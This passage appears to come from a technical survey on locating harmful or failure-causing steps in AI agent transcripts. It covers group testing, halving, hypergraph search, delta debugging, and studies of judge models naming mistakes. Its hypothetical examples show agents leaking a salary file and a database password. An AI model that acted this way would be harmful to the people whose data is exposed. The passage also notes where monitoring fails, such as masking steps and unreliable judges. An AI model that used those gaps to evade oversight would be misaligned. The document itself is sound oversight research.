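Two rounds bring this down to 64 tests, if at most three steps are harmful. The overseer first tests 32 windows of 16 steps. The worst case is two positive windows. Either one could hold two of the harmful steps, so the overseer has to test all 32 steps in them individually. Cicalese and colleagues proved that for long transcripts with few harmful steps, no two-round search with windows does much better. *Overlaps help* (2007) gives improved bounds for searches with a fixed number of rounds.

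Cicalese and Quitzau showed in *2-Stage Fault Tolerant Interval Group Testing* that allowing for *e* wrong verdicts multiplies the number of fixed windows by about 2*e* + 1, because every gap then needs that many window ends. Allowing for one wrong verdict takes about 300 windows to find one harmful step among 200, and 1,536 to find three among 512. With two rounds, allowing for one wrong verdict raises the number of tests needed to find one step among 200 from 15 to roughly 33.

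Windows work best when the harmful steps form an unbroken run, as when an agent sends several private files one after another. If the run is at most eight steps long, halving finds its first step among 512 steps in nine tests, and three more tests on single steps find its last step.

### Pools that follow connections

Step 137 uses the result of step 52, so the two belong in the same pool, but the shortest window that contains both also includes the 84 steps between them. *Graph-Constrained Group Testing* (2010) studies a looser rule, in which the items are points in a network and each pool must follow a path through it. Random walks on the network can produce such pools. For a transcript, the overseer could link two steps whenever one uses the other's result, which would connect step 52 directly to step 137.

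The number of tests needed depends on how well connected the network is. Aldridge and colleagues report that a design that never errs takes *k*² log *n* tests, and that using random walks multiplies this number by *τ*². Here *τ* is the mixing time, roughly the number of moves after which the walk's position no longer depends on where it started. If each step is linked only to its neighbours, *τ* grows with the square of the transcript's length, and the guarantee requires more tests than testing every step singly.

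In a well-connected network, the rule may make pools only slightly less effective. *Unconstraining graph-constrained group testing* (2018) compares pools built from random parts of a network with unrestricted random pools, and finds that the restricted pools do nearly as well in most of the settings tried, which were idealised networks and a type used in data centres. A transcript probably has fewer connections, since many steps use only one or two earlier results.

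Connected pools can also fail when replayed. For example, a path from step 52 to step 137 can leave out the step that looked up the accountant's address, and the email then fails. A replay works only if the pool includes every earlier result that its steps depend on, directly or indirectly. Opening segments always meet this condition, so the overseer can use them without knowing which steps depend on which.

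### Opening segments

The verdict on an opening segment has to change at some point as the segment gets longer, because the empty segment is negative and the whole transcript is positive. If the verdict changes only once, halving finds the change in log₂ *n* tests, rounded up. Under the any-one rule, the verdict can change only once, because a longer segment contains every step of a shorter one.

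Opening segments are a poor choice for a fixed design because each one separates only one pair of neighbouring steps. Locating one step among 200 in a single round therefore takes 199 segments. Running a few tests in parallel is still useful. Testing five segments at a time divides the remaining stretch into six parts, so three rounds are enough for 200 steps.

An earlier version of this search, from 2024, looked for the first error in a language model's written solution to a math problem. The model completed the solution several times from the middle. If any completion reached the right answer, the search moved to the second half, and otherwise to the first. The method suits written reasoning because there are no files or web pages to restore before each completion.

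### The first fatal step

The any-one rule doesn't apply to task failure, but an October 2026 result shows that failed runs also have a single point of change. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) trains small web agents on corrected versions of their own failed runs. A stronger model identifies the first wrong step and rewrites the run from there. This raises the question of whether the step where a run failed is well defined.

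They call a run recoverable after a given step if some sequence of actions within the remaining step budget would still succeed. They proved that every failed run has exactly one first fatal step. Before it, the run was always recoverable, and from that step on it never was. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. The agent has a limited number of steps.
2. The same actions always lead to the same state.
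3. The run gets one verdict, success or failure, at the end.
4. The task was solvable at the start.

If a run is recoverable after step 41, it must also have been recoverable after step 40, because the agent could take step 41 as recorded and go on to succeed. So once a run becomes unrecoverable, it stays that way. Since the run starts out recoverable and ends as a failure, it becomes unrecoverable at exactly one step.

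Halving needs this condition, but no test measures recoverability directly. If an agent resumes after step 40 and succeeds, the run was still recoverable, but a failure is inconclusive because a better agent might have succeeded. Ishmam and Marino had the stronger model take over 15 failed runs at the step it had named, and it completed 14 of them, so those 14 were still recoverable at that step.

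The first fatal step can also come long after the mistake that matters. An agent that wanders from page to page without a serious error reaches its fatal step only when the shortest route to success no longer fits in the budget. Two annotators marked the fatal step by this definition in 200 failed runs. The stronger model was asked to name the earliest step that put the run on the path to failure. It chose an earlier step than the annotators in 93 percent of the runs and the same step in the rest. When the annotators instead marked the start of a loop that the agent never left, the model's choice was earlier than theirs in about two thirds of the runs, the same in about a quarter and later in about a tenth.

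On live websites, the second assumption holds only approximately. A lucky page refresh can bring back an option that the agent had lost.

The same proof works for irreversible harm if "success" means that the run ends without such harm. The office run is then recoverable through step 136, because the agent could still have stopped without sending anything. The first fatal step is step 137, when the agent sends the email, so the copying at step 52 is not fatal. To pick out step 52, the overseer has to ask what this agent was likely to do rather than what the best possible agent could have done.

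### An agent's own chances

Shen and colleagues measure this using prefix values in their October 2026 study of failed coding runs. The prefix value after a step is the probability that the same agent succeeds if it resumes from there with its remaining budget. It starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and is zero at the end of a failed run. If the agent usually succeeds 60 percent of the time, the changes across all steps must add up to a net drop of 60 points, and each step's share of that drop measures its responsibility for the failure. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

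The agent, an open-weight Qwen model with a budget of 100 steps, tried 150 software-repair tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Shen and colleagues studied only failures on the 21 tasks with two to six successes, since an agent that almost always fails has little chance of success to lose. After dropping runs they couldn't rebuild, they had 47 failed runs.

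For each run, they used this schedule:

1. **Rebuild:** re-execute the recorded commands, check the output and files after every step, and save a copy of the environment at each anchor. The anchors are the start, every fifth step up to step 50, every tenth step after that, and the last step but one.
2. **Screen:** resume the agent eight times from each anchor (111 continuations per run, on average).
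3. **Bisect:** where success falls by at least 25 points between two anchors, test the midpoint with eight continuations and move into the half with the larger drop, until only one step is left (35).
4. **Confirm:** raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32 (72).
5. **Find the point of no return:** look for the earliest step after which the chance of success is almost certainly below 15 percent. A step qualifies if none of 24 continuations succeeds (58).
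6. **Check the judges:** run 16 continuations before and 16 after each step that a judge named (55).

Exact rebuilding worked for 74 percent of the runs tried. Each run took an average of 331 continuations, spread over 24 points. Repeatedly halving a run of the median length, 75 steps, would need only seven points if the verdicts were certain, but estimating a probability takes many continuations at each point. At the earlier estimate of 7.5 million tokens for a continuation from the middle of the office run, 331 continuations would use about 2.5 billion tokens, 25,000 times as many as reading the transcript once.

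Tests with real restarts suggest that the measurements are informative. In 30 of the runs, the curve had a point where starting again looked clearly better than continuing. Shen and colleagues ran 240 fresh attempts with the budget that would have been left at those points. These succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing.

### Where the judges pointed

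Four judges, all OpenAI models, read the same 47 transcripts and named the first mistake in each. The table compares their 188 answers with the decisive step, the one with the largest drop in success. In 13 runs, the search narrowed the decisive step down only to a short interval.

| Judge's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On it | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
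| After the point of no return | 43 |
| "No mistake" | 26 |

In one run, the agent looked at the right part of a plotting library at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search because it had decided the bug was somewhere else, and none of 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three judges named step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth named step 49, a passing test.

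The figure of 7 in 188 understates how well the judges did, because the decisive step is itself uncertain. Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their whole schedule, which picked the same step only 28 percent of the time. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, came within three steps of the decisive step in about a third of the runs.

Testing the named steps directly avoids this problem. Success did not drop for 64 of the 95 steps the judges named, or about two thirds. But with 16 continuations on each side, the measured change can be off by 18 points or more by chance, so some of these steps may have done a little damage. On a second, weaker agent with 60 failed runs, success did not drop for 63 percent of the labeled steps.

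A software engineer who labelled 30 of the runs did not do much better. The engineer named a mistake in 23 of them but picked the decisive step in only two. The engineer flagged only one of the ten successful runs that Shen and colleagues had mixed in, while each of the two newest judges flagged eight.

In simulations with GPT-6.1 Sol's labels, starting the search at the step a judge names reduced the average number of continuations only from 276 to 255, with about the same accuracy. The reduction was small because a large drop turned up at the named step in only 40 of 940 attempts, and in the rest the search had to continue elsewhere.

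These results concern lost chances of success, so they don't show that judges are equally poor at finding harm. A judge has a better chance of catching step 137, because the salary file's name appears in the log. Step 52 is more like the decisive steps in the coding runs, which were mostly ordinary reads made before the agent had changed any code.

### Sudden loss and gradual erosion

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and an erosion otherwise. Of the 47 runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. In one erosion, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded after step 5. The agent's chances then shrank over about twenty steps while it pursued a wrong idea about a mathematical function, and the point of no return came at step 28.

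A cliff has one step that a search can find. On simulated cliffs with a drop of at least 40 points, the method's answer was within one step of the correct one 94 percent of the time. In an erosion, the largest drop may be only slightly larger than several others. For example, an agent might lose 60 points in twelve drops of about five points each. Even with 32 continuations on each side of a step, the standard error of a measured drop is up to 12 points, so which drop looks largest is largely due to chance.

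Halving with a threshold doesn't solve this, because it always returns a single step. Suppose the office agent had moved towards the leak gradually, so that the leak followed in 10 percent of the runs resumed after step 30, 30 percent after step 52, 55 percent after step 80 and 80 percent after step 110. If the rate changed only at those steps, a threshold of 25 percent would select step 52, one of 50 percent step 80, and one of 75 percent step 110. Each answer is correct for its threshold, but none of these steps caused the leak on its own.

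For an erosion, the overseer can report the stretch over which the risk grew and the step after which the leak was almost certain. That step corresponds to the point of no return, which Shen and colleagues found in all 47 runs and consider more reliable than the decisive step. It came a median of 2 steps after the largest drop in cliffs and 13 steps after it in erosions.

Some erosion comes only from the step budget, which ran out in about 31 percent of the continuations. When Shen and colleagues screened ten runs again with the full budget at every anchor, the decisive step moved later in four of them. In a search for harm, a short budget has the opposite effect, because it can end a continuation before the leak happens.

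### Recovery

When an agent undoes its mistake, the verdict changes more than once. Suppose the office agent copies the salary file into the attachments folder at step 30, removes it at step 45 and copies it back at step 52. Resumption tests are positive after steps 30 to 44, negative after steps 45 to 51, and positive again from step 52 on.

Halving still ends at a change from negative to positive, because it always keeps a stretch that starts with a negative and ends with a positive. Which change it finds depends on where the tests fall. Here the test after step 50 is negative, so the search moves to the later steps and correctly ends at step 52. If the agent had copied the file back at step 48, the test after step 50 would have been positive, and the search would have ended at step 30, a mistake the agent had already corrected.

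Recovery is compatible with the theorem about fatal steps. A run is recoverable as long as any agent could still save it, so a run that becomes unrecoverable stays that way. But a particular agent's chance of success can rise during a run, for instance when it notices an error. In one coding run, 2 of 8 continuations succeeded after step 60 and all 8 succeeded after step 70. Shen and colleagues found only two recoveries too large to be explained by chance. However, 33 of the 47 curves rose by at least 25 points somewhere, mostly because of noise, and a search by halves can't distinguish noise from recovery while it is running.

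Shen and colleagues screen at regular anchors before halving, which can reveal a recovery that lasts longer than the gap between anchors. An overseer can then search each rise in risk separately. Shen and colleagues also fit a curve that can only fall. This makes the largest drop easier to identify but flattens any real recovery, so the overseer should look at the raw counts too.

A test can catch harm that a later step undoes if it checks whether the harm happened at any point. Suppose an agent makes a folder of salaries public at step 60 and private again at step 70. A program that replays opening segments of the transcript and checks only whether the folder is public at the end will mark the segment up to step 80 negative. If the program instead checks whether the folder was ever public, every segment that includes step 60 is positive, and halving finds that step.

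## Harm that needs several steps together

Some harm happens only when two or more steps are present together, so an overseer who tests pools of steps other than opening segments of the transcript can miss it entirely.

Suppose a coding agent reads a database password at step 61 of a 200-step run and saves it in its notes. At step 164, it posts the notes on a public web page. A program tests selected steps by replaying them and checking whether the password has become public. The test is negative for steps 1 to 100 because the notes stay private. It is also negative for steps 101 to 200 because the posted notes contain no password. The test is positive for the whole run, but the overseer has no positive half to search.

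An overseer who follows plain halving won't notice the problem. After steps 1 to 100 test negative, the overseer assumes the harm is in steps 101 to 200. Every later pool also tests negative, and the overseer ends up identifying step 200 as the harmful one, though it is harmless.

### Minimal harmful sets

Steps 61 and 164 form a minimal harmful set, which means they are harmful together but harmless if the overseer removes either one. In the office run, the minimal harmful set for a replay test contains steps 52 and 137, plus any other step the email depended on.

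Most of the theory covers the monotone case, in which adding steps to a harmful pool never removes the harm. A pool is then positive exactly when it contains every step of at least one minimal harmful set. The any-one rule is the special case in which every minimal harmful set has a single step.

Mathematicians call this problem learning a hidden hypergraph. A hypergraph is a collection of points and certain groups of those points, called edges. Here the points are steps and the edges are minimal harmful sets. *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) gives an example from chemistry, in which some groups of chemicals react and a test tube shows a reaction if it contains at least one complete group.

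*Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (2025) describes the problem as group testing with a constraint. If the harm comes from a pair of steps, the items to test are the 19,900 possible pairs in a 200-step run. The overseer can't pool these pairs freely, because any pool of 100 steps tests all 4,950 pairs within it.

### Finding one set

A small change to halving is enough to find a harmful set in the monotone case:

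1. Find by halving the shortest opening segment that is still positive. Its last step must be part of a harmful set, because the segment is negative without it.
2. Keep that step in every later pool, and drop the steps after it that the search hasn't kept.
3. Test the kept steps alone. If they are positive, they are a minimal harmful set, and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, find the shortest opening segment that is positive when combined with the kept steps. Go back to line 2 with its last step.

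For the password leak, the search goes like this:

| Stage | Opening segments tested, in order | Kept steps in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1–100, 1–150, 1–175, 1–163, 1–169, 1–166, 1–165, 1–164 | None | Finds step 164 |
| Check | None | 164 | Negative |
| Halving | 1–82, 1–41, 1–62, 1–52, 1–57, 1–60, 1–61 | 164 | Finds step 61 |
| Check | None | 61 and 164 | Positive |

The harm requires both step 61 and step 164. Step 61 alone is not enough, because it falls within steps 1–163, which tested negative as a group. Step 164 also tested negative on its own.

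Halving finds each step among 200 in at most eight tests, so it finds a pair in at most 16, plus the two checks if the overseer doesn't know that the set is a pair. By the counting bound, no method can be guaranteed to find a pair in fewer than 15 tests. For a set of *r* steps among *n*, Angluin and Chen give a total of *r* log₂ *n*, leaving out the checks. Their version halves arbitrary groups of steps instead of opening segments, and it can be used when *r* is unknown. They also describe a randomised version that runs many tests in parallel and needs about four rounds on average for a single pair.

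The search needs more correct verdicts in a row than plain halving does. If each verdict is right 90 percent of the time, the chance that all 16 are right is only 19 percent. An overseer with an unreliable judge could give each of the 19,900 pairs a probability and update the probabilities after every verdict, as in the search for single steps.

### Leaving steps out

If the run has only one minimal harmful set, a pool is negative exactly when it leaves out at least one step of that set. The overseer can therefore treat the omitted steps as the pool and swap positive with negative. The any-one rule then holds again, with the *r* steps of the set counting as the *r* harmful steps, so all the earlier designs can be used. For example, the 56 fixed pools for up to three harmful steps among 512 become 56 replays that each leave out 64 steps.

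Each pool must therefore keep most of the steps. If a random pool keeps each step with probability *p*, it contains all *r* steps needed for the harm with probability *pʳ*. This is an even chance when *p* is 2^(−1/*r*), or 71 percent for a pair. Each positive pool rules out the steps it left out, since the harm happened without them. The table shows how many random pools give at least a 95 percent chance of ruling out every unnecessary step in a 200-step run.

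| Steps in the harmful set | Share of steps to keep | Pools needed | Pools needed if each keeps half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 71% | 53 | 63 |
| 3 | 79% | 77 | 129 |
| 5 | 87% | 124 | 526 |
| 8 | 92% | 195 | 4,222 |

When the harm needs eight steps together, random pools take almost as many tests as leaving out one step at a time, which takes 200 and never gives a wrong answer if the verdicts are correct. The adaptive search needs about 64 tests. Large pools also increase dilution for a judge who reads them.

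### Looking for other sets

Once the overseer has found steps 61 and 164, two more tests show whether the run contains another minimal harmful set. One pool is the whole run without step 61, and the other is the run without step 164. Any other minimal harmful set must lack at least one of these steps, because a larger set containing both wouldn't be minimal. If both pools are negative, there is no other minimal harmful set.

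Suppose the agent also posted its notes at step 180. The run without step 164 is then still positive, but the run without step 61 is negative, which means every harmful set contains step 61. If the overseer puts step 61 in every pool, the posting steps follow the any-one rule, and ordinary repeated halving finds them all.

The search is also easy when no step belongs to more than one harmful set. The overseer removes each set after finding it and searches the remaining steps. This takes many rounds, but *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) shows how to finish in a number proportional to log³ *n*. Its upper limit on the number of tests is proportional to *n* log⁵ *n*, which for 200 steps is far more than testing every pair would take, so the result matters mainly for theory.

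In general, the overseer has to leave out one step from every known harmful set, in every possible combination. For *m* pairs with no steps in common, this takes 2ᵐ pools, and no cleverer method can avoid it in the worst case:

1. Suppose the overseer already knows *m* separate harmful pairs. There may also be one more harmful set, which takes one step from each pair. It could be any of 2ᵐ different sets.
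2. A pool that contains both steps of a known pair is positive whether or not the extra set exists, so its verdict gives no information.
3. Any other pool contains at most one step from each pair. It can contain the extra set only if it has the same step from every pair.
4. Each test therefore checks at most one of the 2ᵐ possibilities. If no extra set exists, the overseer needs 2ᵐ tests to be certain of it.

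With the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, for instance, only a pool with steps 1, 4 and 5 but not 2, 3 or 6 can reveal the harmful set {1, 4, 5}. Taking one step from each pair gives eight such sets to check. Ten pairs would require 1,024 tests, and twenty pairs would require more than a million for only 40 steps. Accepting some risk of missing a harmful set helps little, since checking half the possibilities finds a randomly chosen extra set only half the time.

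Angluin and Chen (2004), in *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge*, proved more generally that the number of tests needed to find *m* harmful sets of at most *r* steps each grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as (2*m*/*r*)^(*r*/2). Their proof also uses pairs to hide a larger set. In their 2006 paper, they identify the mixture of sizes as the main obstacle. If every harmful set has exactly *r* steps, their method needs a number of tests proportional to *m*, multiplied by 2⁴ʳ and some smaller factors. But 2⁴ʳ is 256 for pairs, so this guarantee has little practical value for a run with only 19,900 possible pairs.

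Finding a few small harmful sets in a long transcript takes far fewer tests. *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (2016) proves that *s* harmful sets of at most *ℓ* steps each can be found among *n* steps with about *sℓ* log₂ *n* tests, when *s* and *ℓ* stay fixed as *n* grows. This matches the counting bound. It is consistent with the exponential limit because 2ᵐ depends on the number of harmful sets and not on the length of the transcript. For two harmful pairs among 200 steps, the formula gives about 31 tests, ignoring smaller terms.

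### When any few of many steps are enough

Some harms have many minimal harmful sets but a simple cause. Suppose an agent may pay a supplier up to $10,000 in total without approval, and six of its steps each pay $4,000. Any three of these payments exceed the limit and no two do, so there are 20 minimal harmful sets, but the overseer only has to find six steps.

This is threshold group testing, in which a test is positive if the pool contains at least *t* defective items. Here *t* is three. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) describes a way to turn it into ordinary group testing when *t* − 1 defective items are already known. The tester adds those items to every pool, so the test is positive if the pool contains at least one other defective item.

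The overseer can use the earlier search to find three of the payments in about 24 tests, then keep two of them in every pool. Adding any one of the other payments then makes a pool positive, so the overseer can find the rest one at a time by halving.

Another way is to include each item *t* times, so that one defective item reaches the threshold alone. A replay could do this by making each payment three times in the copied environment. Repetition would not work for a step such as deleting a file, which has no further effect after the first time.

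If the overseer has to fix all the pools in advance, they should be larger than in ordinary group testing. Van der Hofstad and colleagues calculate that, when prevalence is low, the best random pool contains an average of 0.69 defective items if one is enough for a positive and 2.67 if three are necessary. With six payments among 200 steps, that means pools of about 89 steps instead of 23.

Research on threshold group testing found that, in very long transcripts, a threshold of two takes as many tests as ordinary group testing when harmful steps are rare, and fewer when they are more common. For higher thresholds, the savings depend on an unproved conjecture. If harmful steps are a constant share of the transcript, the results suggest that thresholds make the search harder, unless the tester uses known harmful steps or repeats steps.

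A judge who reads excerpts may not have a sharp threshold. One suspicious payment might always pass and three might always get a positive, while two could go either way. Damaschke's original 2006 version of the problem allows for this gap. *Improved Constructions for Non-adaptive Threshold Group Testing* (2010) cites Damaschke's result that a tester can identify the defective items only if there are enough of them to guarantee a positive. A flag on the whole transcript doesn't prove that it contains three suspicious payments, because two might have triggered the flag.

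### Delta debugging

Software engineers have searched for small sets of causes since around 2000, using a method called delta debugging. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, start with an input that makes a program fail and remove parts of it for as long as the failure remains. Their algorithm, ddmin, works on a transcript as follows:

1. Divide the steps into two parts of about equal size.
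2. Test each part alone. If one is positive, discard everything else and go back to line 1.
3. If none is positive, test the run with each part left out in turn. If one of these larger pools is positive, discard the missing part. Keep the other parts as they are and go back to line 2. If only one part remains, go back to line 1.
4. If nothing in lines 2 and 3 is positive, divide the steps into twice as many parts and go back to line 2. If every part is already a single step, stop.

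*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) traces the algorithm on an eight-line program that should print the numbers 1 to 7 but prints 10 instead of 7. The bug is in line 8, and the program won't run without line 1, so the algorithm should end with those two lines.

| Parts | Tests | Repeats of earlier tests | Lines left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
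| 2 | 2 | 0 | All eight |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1, 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 8 |

The trace has 28 tests, or 16 if the program remembers earlier results. The search with opening segments would take seven.

The difference can be far greater for long inputs. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the 2002 paper, proves that ddmin needs *n*² + 3*n* tests in the worst case, which is 40,600 for a 200-step run. In that case, the algorithm first uses 4*n* tests to split the input into single items without removing any. It then removes one item at a time, always trying the removable one last, which takes another *n*² − *n* tests. If one item causes the failure by itself, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests, about twice as many as halving, because it may test both halves.

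In return, ddmin gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the monotone assumption. The set it returns always tests positive, and removing any single step from that set always leaves a pool that doesn't test positive. Removing two steps at once might still leave a positive pool, and a smaller harmful set may exist elsewhere in the run. The algorithm also handles tests that crash or give no clear result, as replays with missing steps often do, by treating them as negatives.

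One of Zeller's case studies resembles an agent transcript. A web browser crashed after a user tried to print a page, and a program recorded 95 mouse and keyboard actions. After 82 replays, ddmin reduced them to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it.

Zeller also found that ddmin's result depends on how precisely the test defines the failure. ddmin reduced a text-processing tool's input to 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but only to 6,749 when the crash had to occur at the same place in the program as the original. The shorter input had triggered a different crash. In a search for harm, a test that accepts any leak could likewise lead to a leak that never happened, so the program should check that the file and recipient match those in the record.

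### Steps that hide harm

The monotone assumption fails when one step hides the harm that others cause. Software engineers call this masking, but it is different from the masking that limits fixed pools. Suppose the coding agent deletes the password from its notes at step 70 and undoes the deletion at step 90. Replaying steps 61 and 164 alone still leaks the password. Adding step 70 but not step 90 makes the pool negative, although the pool still contains the harmful pair.

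A pool can then test negative even though a smaller pool within it is positive, so the search with opening segments can return too many steps. It finds step 164 as before, but the pool of steps 1 to 82 plus step 164 is now negative because of step 70. The search moves to later steps and finds step 90, then step 61. These three steps are positive together, but the leak also happens without step 90. Retesting the answer with each step removed in turn would reveal this and would take three tests.

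A similar effect appeared in another of Zeller's case studies, where a C compiler crashed on a program but stopped crashing when Zeller switched on 31 extra options. To find which options prevented the crash, he ran ddmin on them with the verdict reversed, so that a test was positive if the compiler worked. He found one in seven tests, removed it, and found a second in another seven. An overseer who suspects masking can search the same way for the step that turns a positive pool negative.

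Tao and Xue treat monotonicity as a matter of degree. While ddmin runs, their method counts how many results fit the monotone assumption and how many violate it. The better the fit, the more likely the method is to skip a pool contained in one that already tested negative. This cut processing time by 59 percent compared with one tool and by 22 percent compared with another, and the final programs were slightly smaller. Skipping is riskier in a search for harm, where a wrongly skipped pool might have been the only one to reveal a leak.

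### Replays of failed coding runs

The largest experiment on reducing agent transcripts is a replay study in *VERSE*, from October 2026, which concerns task failure, not harm. The study used about 300 software-repair tasks, each with one successful and one failed run by the same agent. It counted every message as a step, so an action and its result are two steps.

A language model, which the team called the supervisor, read each failed run and proposed a subset of steps to keep. A program replayed the actions in that subset in a fresh copy of the environment. The agent then continued on its own from there until it stopped. The team accepted the subset only if the new run failed exactly the same tests as the original.

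In one example, a run of 103 steps failed 14 tests. The supervisor first proposed eight steps and then twelve, but each replay reproduced only five of the failures. A different set of twelve steps reproduced all 14.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 298 | 299 |
| Runs with an accepted subset | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Subsets accepted at the first proposal | 68.8% | 80.3% |
| Median steps in the original | 129 | 127 |
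| Median steps in the subset | 8 | 4 |

The first proposed subset was usually accepted, so this approach takes far fewer tests than a blind search. Finding a set of eight steps among 129 by testing opening segments would take about 56 tests. But an accepted subset may include unnecessary steps, because acceptance requires only that the failure recur.

The agent also continued on its own after the last kept step, so it could repeat a mistake it tends to make, whatever steps the subset contained. In five of the 235 accepted subsets from failed runs, the failure appeared without any of the agent's recorded edits. Subsets from successful runs were even shorter, which is consistent with this explanation, since an agent that can solve a task needs little help from its earlier run. The reduction to eight steps is therefore weak evidence about how many steps a typical failure needs, let alone a typical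 harm.

The team also planted faults in 297 successful runs, after checking that each run still succeeded when replayed unchanged. They made 3,868 valid changes, each to a single step, using 15 kinds of fault, and 35.7 percent of the changes turned the success into a failure. Faults in tool calls, reasoning and edits did so 44 to 50 percent of the time, and faults in the agent's context only 6.7 percent of the time. Repeating a retry loop nearly always caused a failure, while shortening the context almost never did.

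Two faults together caused a failure in 81.0 percent of 780 trials. This rate does not by itself show that faults combine to cause failures that neither causes alone, because two independent faults that each caused a failure 56 percent of the time would also reach 81 percent. The pairs also came from only three combinations of fault types. Showing that a failure needs both faults would require counting the runs in which each fault was harmless alone but the two together caused a failure.

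The team also used the planted faults to measure how well the supervisor could locate a fault by reading. In 1,354 runs that failed because of one planted fault, it named the exact step 36.9 percent of the time and came within one step 57.3 percent of the time. Its first choice of fault type was right 62.0 percent of the time, and its short list included the right type 98.7 percent of the time.

Accuracy varied widely with the type of fault. The supervisor exactly located 95.6 percent of corrupted tool arguments but none of the duplicated retries. When the fault made the agent stop too early, the supervisor always picked the message just after the fault, which is wrong under exact scoring. On 208 failed runs with human labels, its first choice was a labelled step 22.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for a random guess.

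### Causing harm and preventing it

The study also found that 50.3 percent of the failed runs succeeded when the supervisor could edit one step. With up to five edits allowed, 67.1 percent succeeded, and the supervisor made only 1.65 edits on average. A repair had to succeed twice to count, which makes luck less likely. A control with the original action, like the one Canale and Soulis used, would have shown how much luck remained.

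Reproducing a failure took eight steps, while preventing one often took a single edit, because a set of steps that is enough to cause harm differs from a set whose correction prevents it. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a method for locating errors in failed runs, defines the decisive step set as the smallest set of steps whose correction would lead to the expected outcome. Earlier steps stay as they were, and later steps may adapt to the correction. Only steps in which the agent makes its own decision count, so a message that merely passes on information can't be decisive.

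For harm, the expected outcome is a run without the harm. The table compares the two kinds of set, assuming that correcting a step makes it harmless and leaves the later steps unchanged.

| What happened | Smallest set that is enough for harm | Smallest set whose correction prevents all harm |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful email, at step 137 | 137 | 137 |
| Harmful emails at steps 137, 300 and 451 | Any one of them | All three |
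| Password saved at step 61 and posted at step 164 | Both steps | Either step |
| Password saved at step 61 and posted at steps 164 and 180 | 61 with either post | 61 |

In the monotone case, correcting a set of steps prevents all harm exactly when the set contains at least one step from every minimal harmful set, so *m* separate pairs require correcting at least *m* steps. This rule can fail when there is masking. If the agent deleted the password at step 70 and restored it at step 90, correcting step 90 alone would prevent the leak, even though step 90 isn't in the pair that is enough to cause it.

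Letting later steps adapt can also change the answer. One early correction, such as telling the agent which files are private, might prevent all three harmful emails. But an agent that still has to ask for help may post its notes again after the overseer corrects step 164. Rafi and colleagues focus on failures that one correction can fix, because their benchmark marks a single step per run.

An overseer dealing with a leak needs the sets of steps that were enough to cause it, because they show which password became public and where. To stop the next leak, the overseer needs a step whose correction would have prevented this one. Correcting either step would have prevented the password leak, but correcting step 61 also protects against any later post.

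## Locating steps from many flagged transcripts when excerpts cannot be tested

An overseer can't always choose which excerpts of a transcript to test. The agent may have worked on live websites that nobody can restore, and the flags may come from customers' complaints or from a judge that is reliable only on complete transcripts. If there are many transcripts, though, each one can serve as a pool of steps that already has a verdict.

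The items then have to be kinds of step, because an individual step occurs in only one run. One such kind is sending a file to an outside address, which can occur in hundreds of runs, some flagged and some not. Once the overseer knows which kinds of step lead to flags, finding them in a particular transcript is easy.

### Transcripts as pools

Here are six short runs by an office agent. Suppose every flag is correct and the any-one rule holds for kinds of step.

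| Transcript | Kinds of step in it | Flagged | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search folders, edit a report, email a colleague | No | All three are harmless |
| 2 | Search folders, delete a draft, email a colleague | No | Deleting a draft is harmless |
| 3 | Search folders, edit a report, share a folder publicly | Yes | Sharing publicly is harmful |
| 4 | Search folders, compress files, upload to an outside site | Yes | Compressing or uploading is harmful, or both |
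| 5 | Edit a report, delete a draft, compress files, upload to an outside site | Yes | The same |
| 6 | Email a colleague, share a folder publicly, compress files, upload to an outside site | Yes | Nothing new |

The reasoning is the same as in decoding fixed pools by clearing. Transcripts 1 and 2 clear four kinds of step, which leaves public sharing as the only possible cause of the flag on transcript 3.

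More transcripts like these would not show whether compressing or uploading caused the flags. This agent compresses files only when it is about to upload them, so the two steps always appear in the same runs. An overseer who designs the pools can put the two steps in different pools, but here the agent's habits determine which steps appear together. One unflagged run in which the agent compressed files and emailed them to a colleague would clear compressing.

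Rare kinds of step take many unflagged runs to clear. If 100 harmless kinds each appear in 5 percent of these runs, independently of one another, the overseer needs about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of clearing them all.

Clearing also fails when a step is harmful only in context. Emailing the accountant is harmless in most runs, so it is cleared as soon as it appears in an unflagged run, and the run that leaked the salaries may then have no suspects left. If that happens, the overseer at least learns that the kinds are too broad. The overseer could make "emails an outsider a file with personal data" a separate kind, but narrower kinds appear in fewer transcripts, and someone has to guess which details matter. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains safety monitors for agents that use computers, labels only complete runs because an action's safety can depend on the rest of the run.

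### Ranking suspects instead of clearing them

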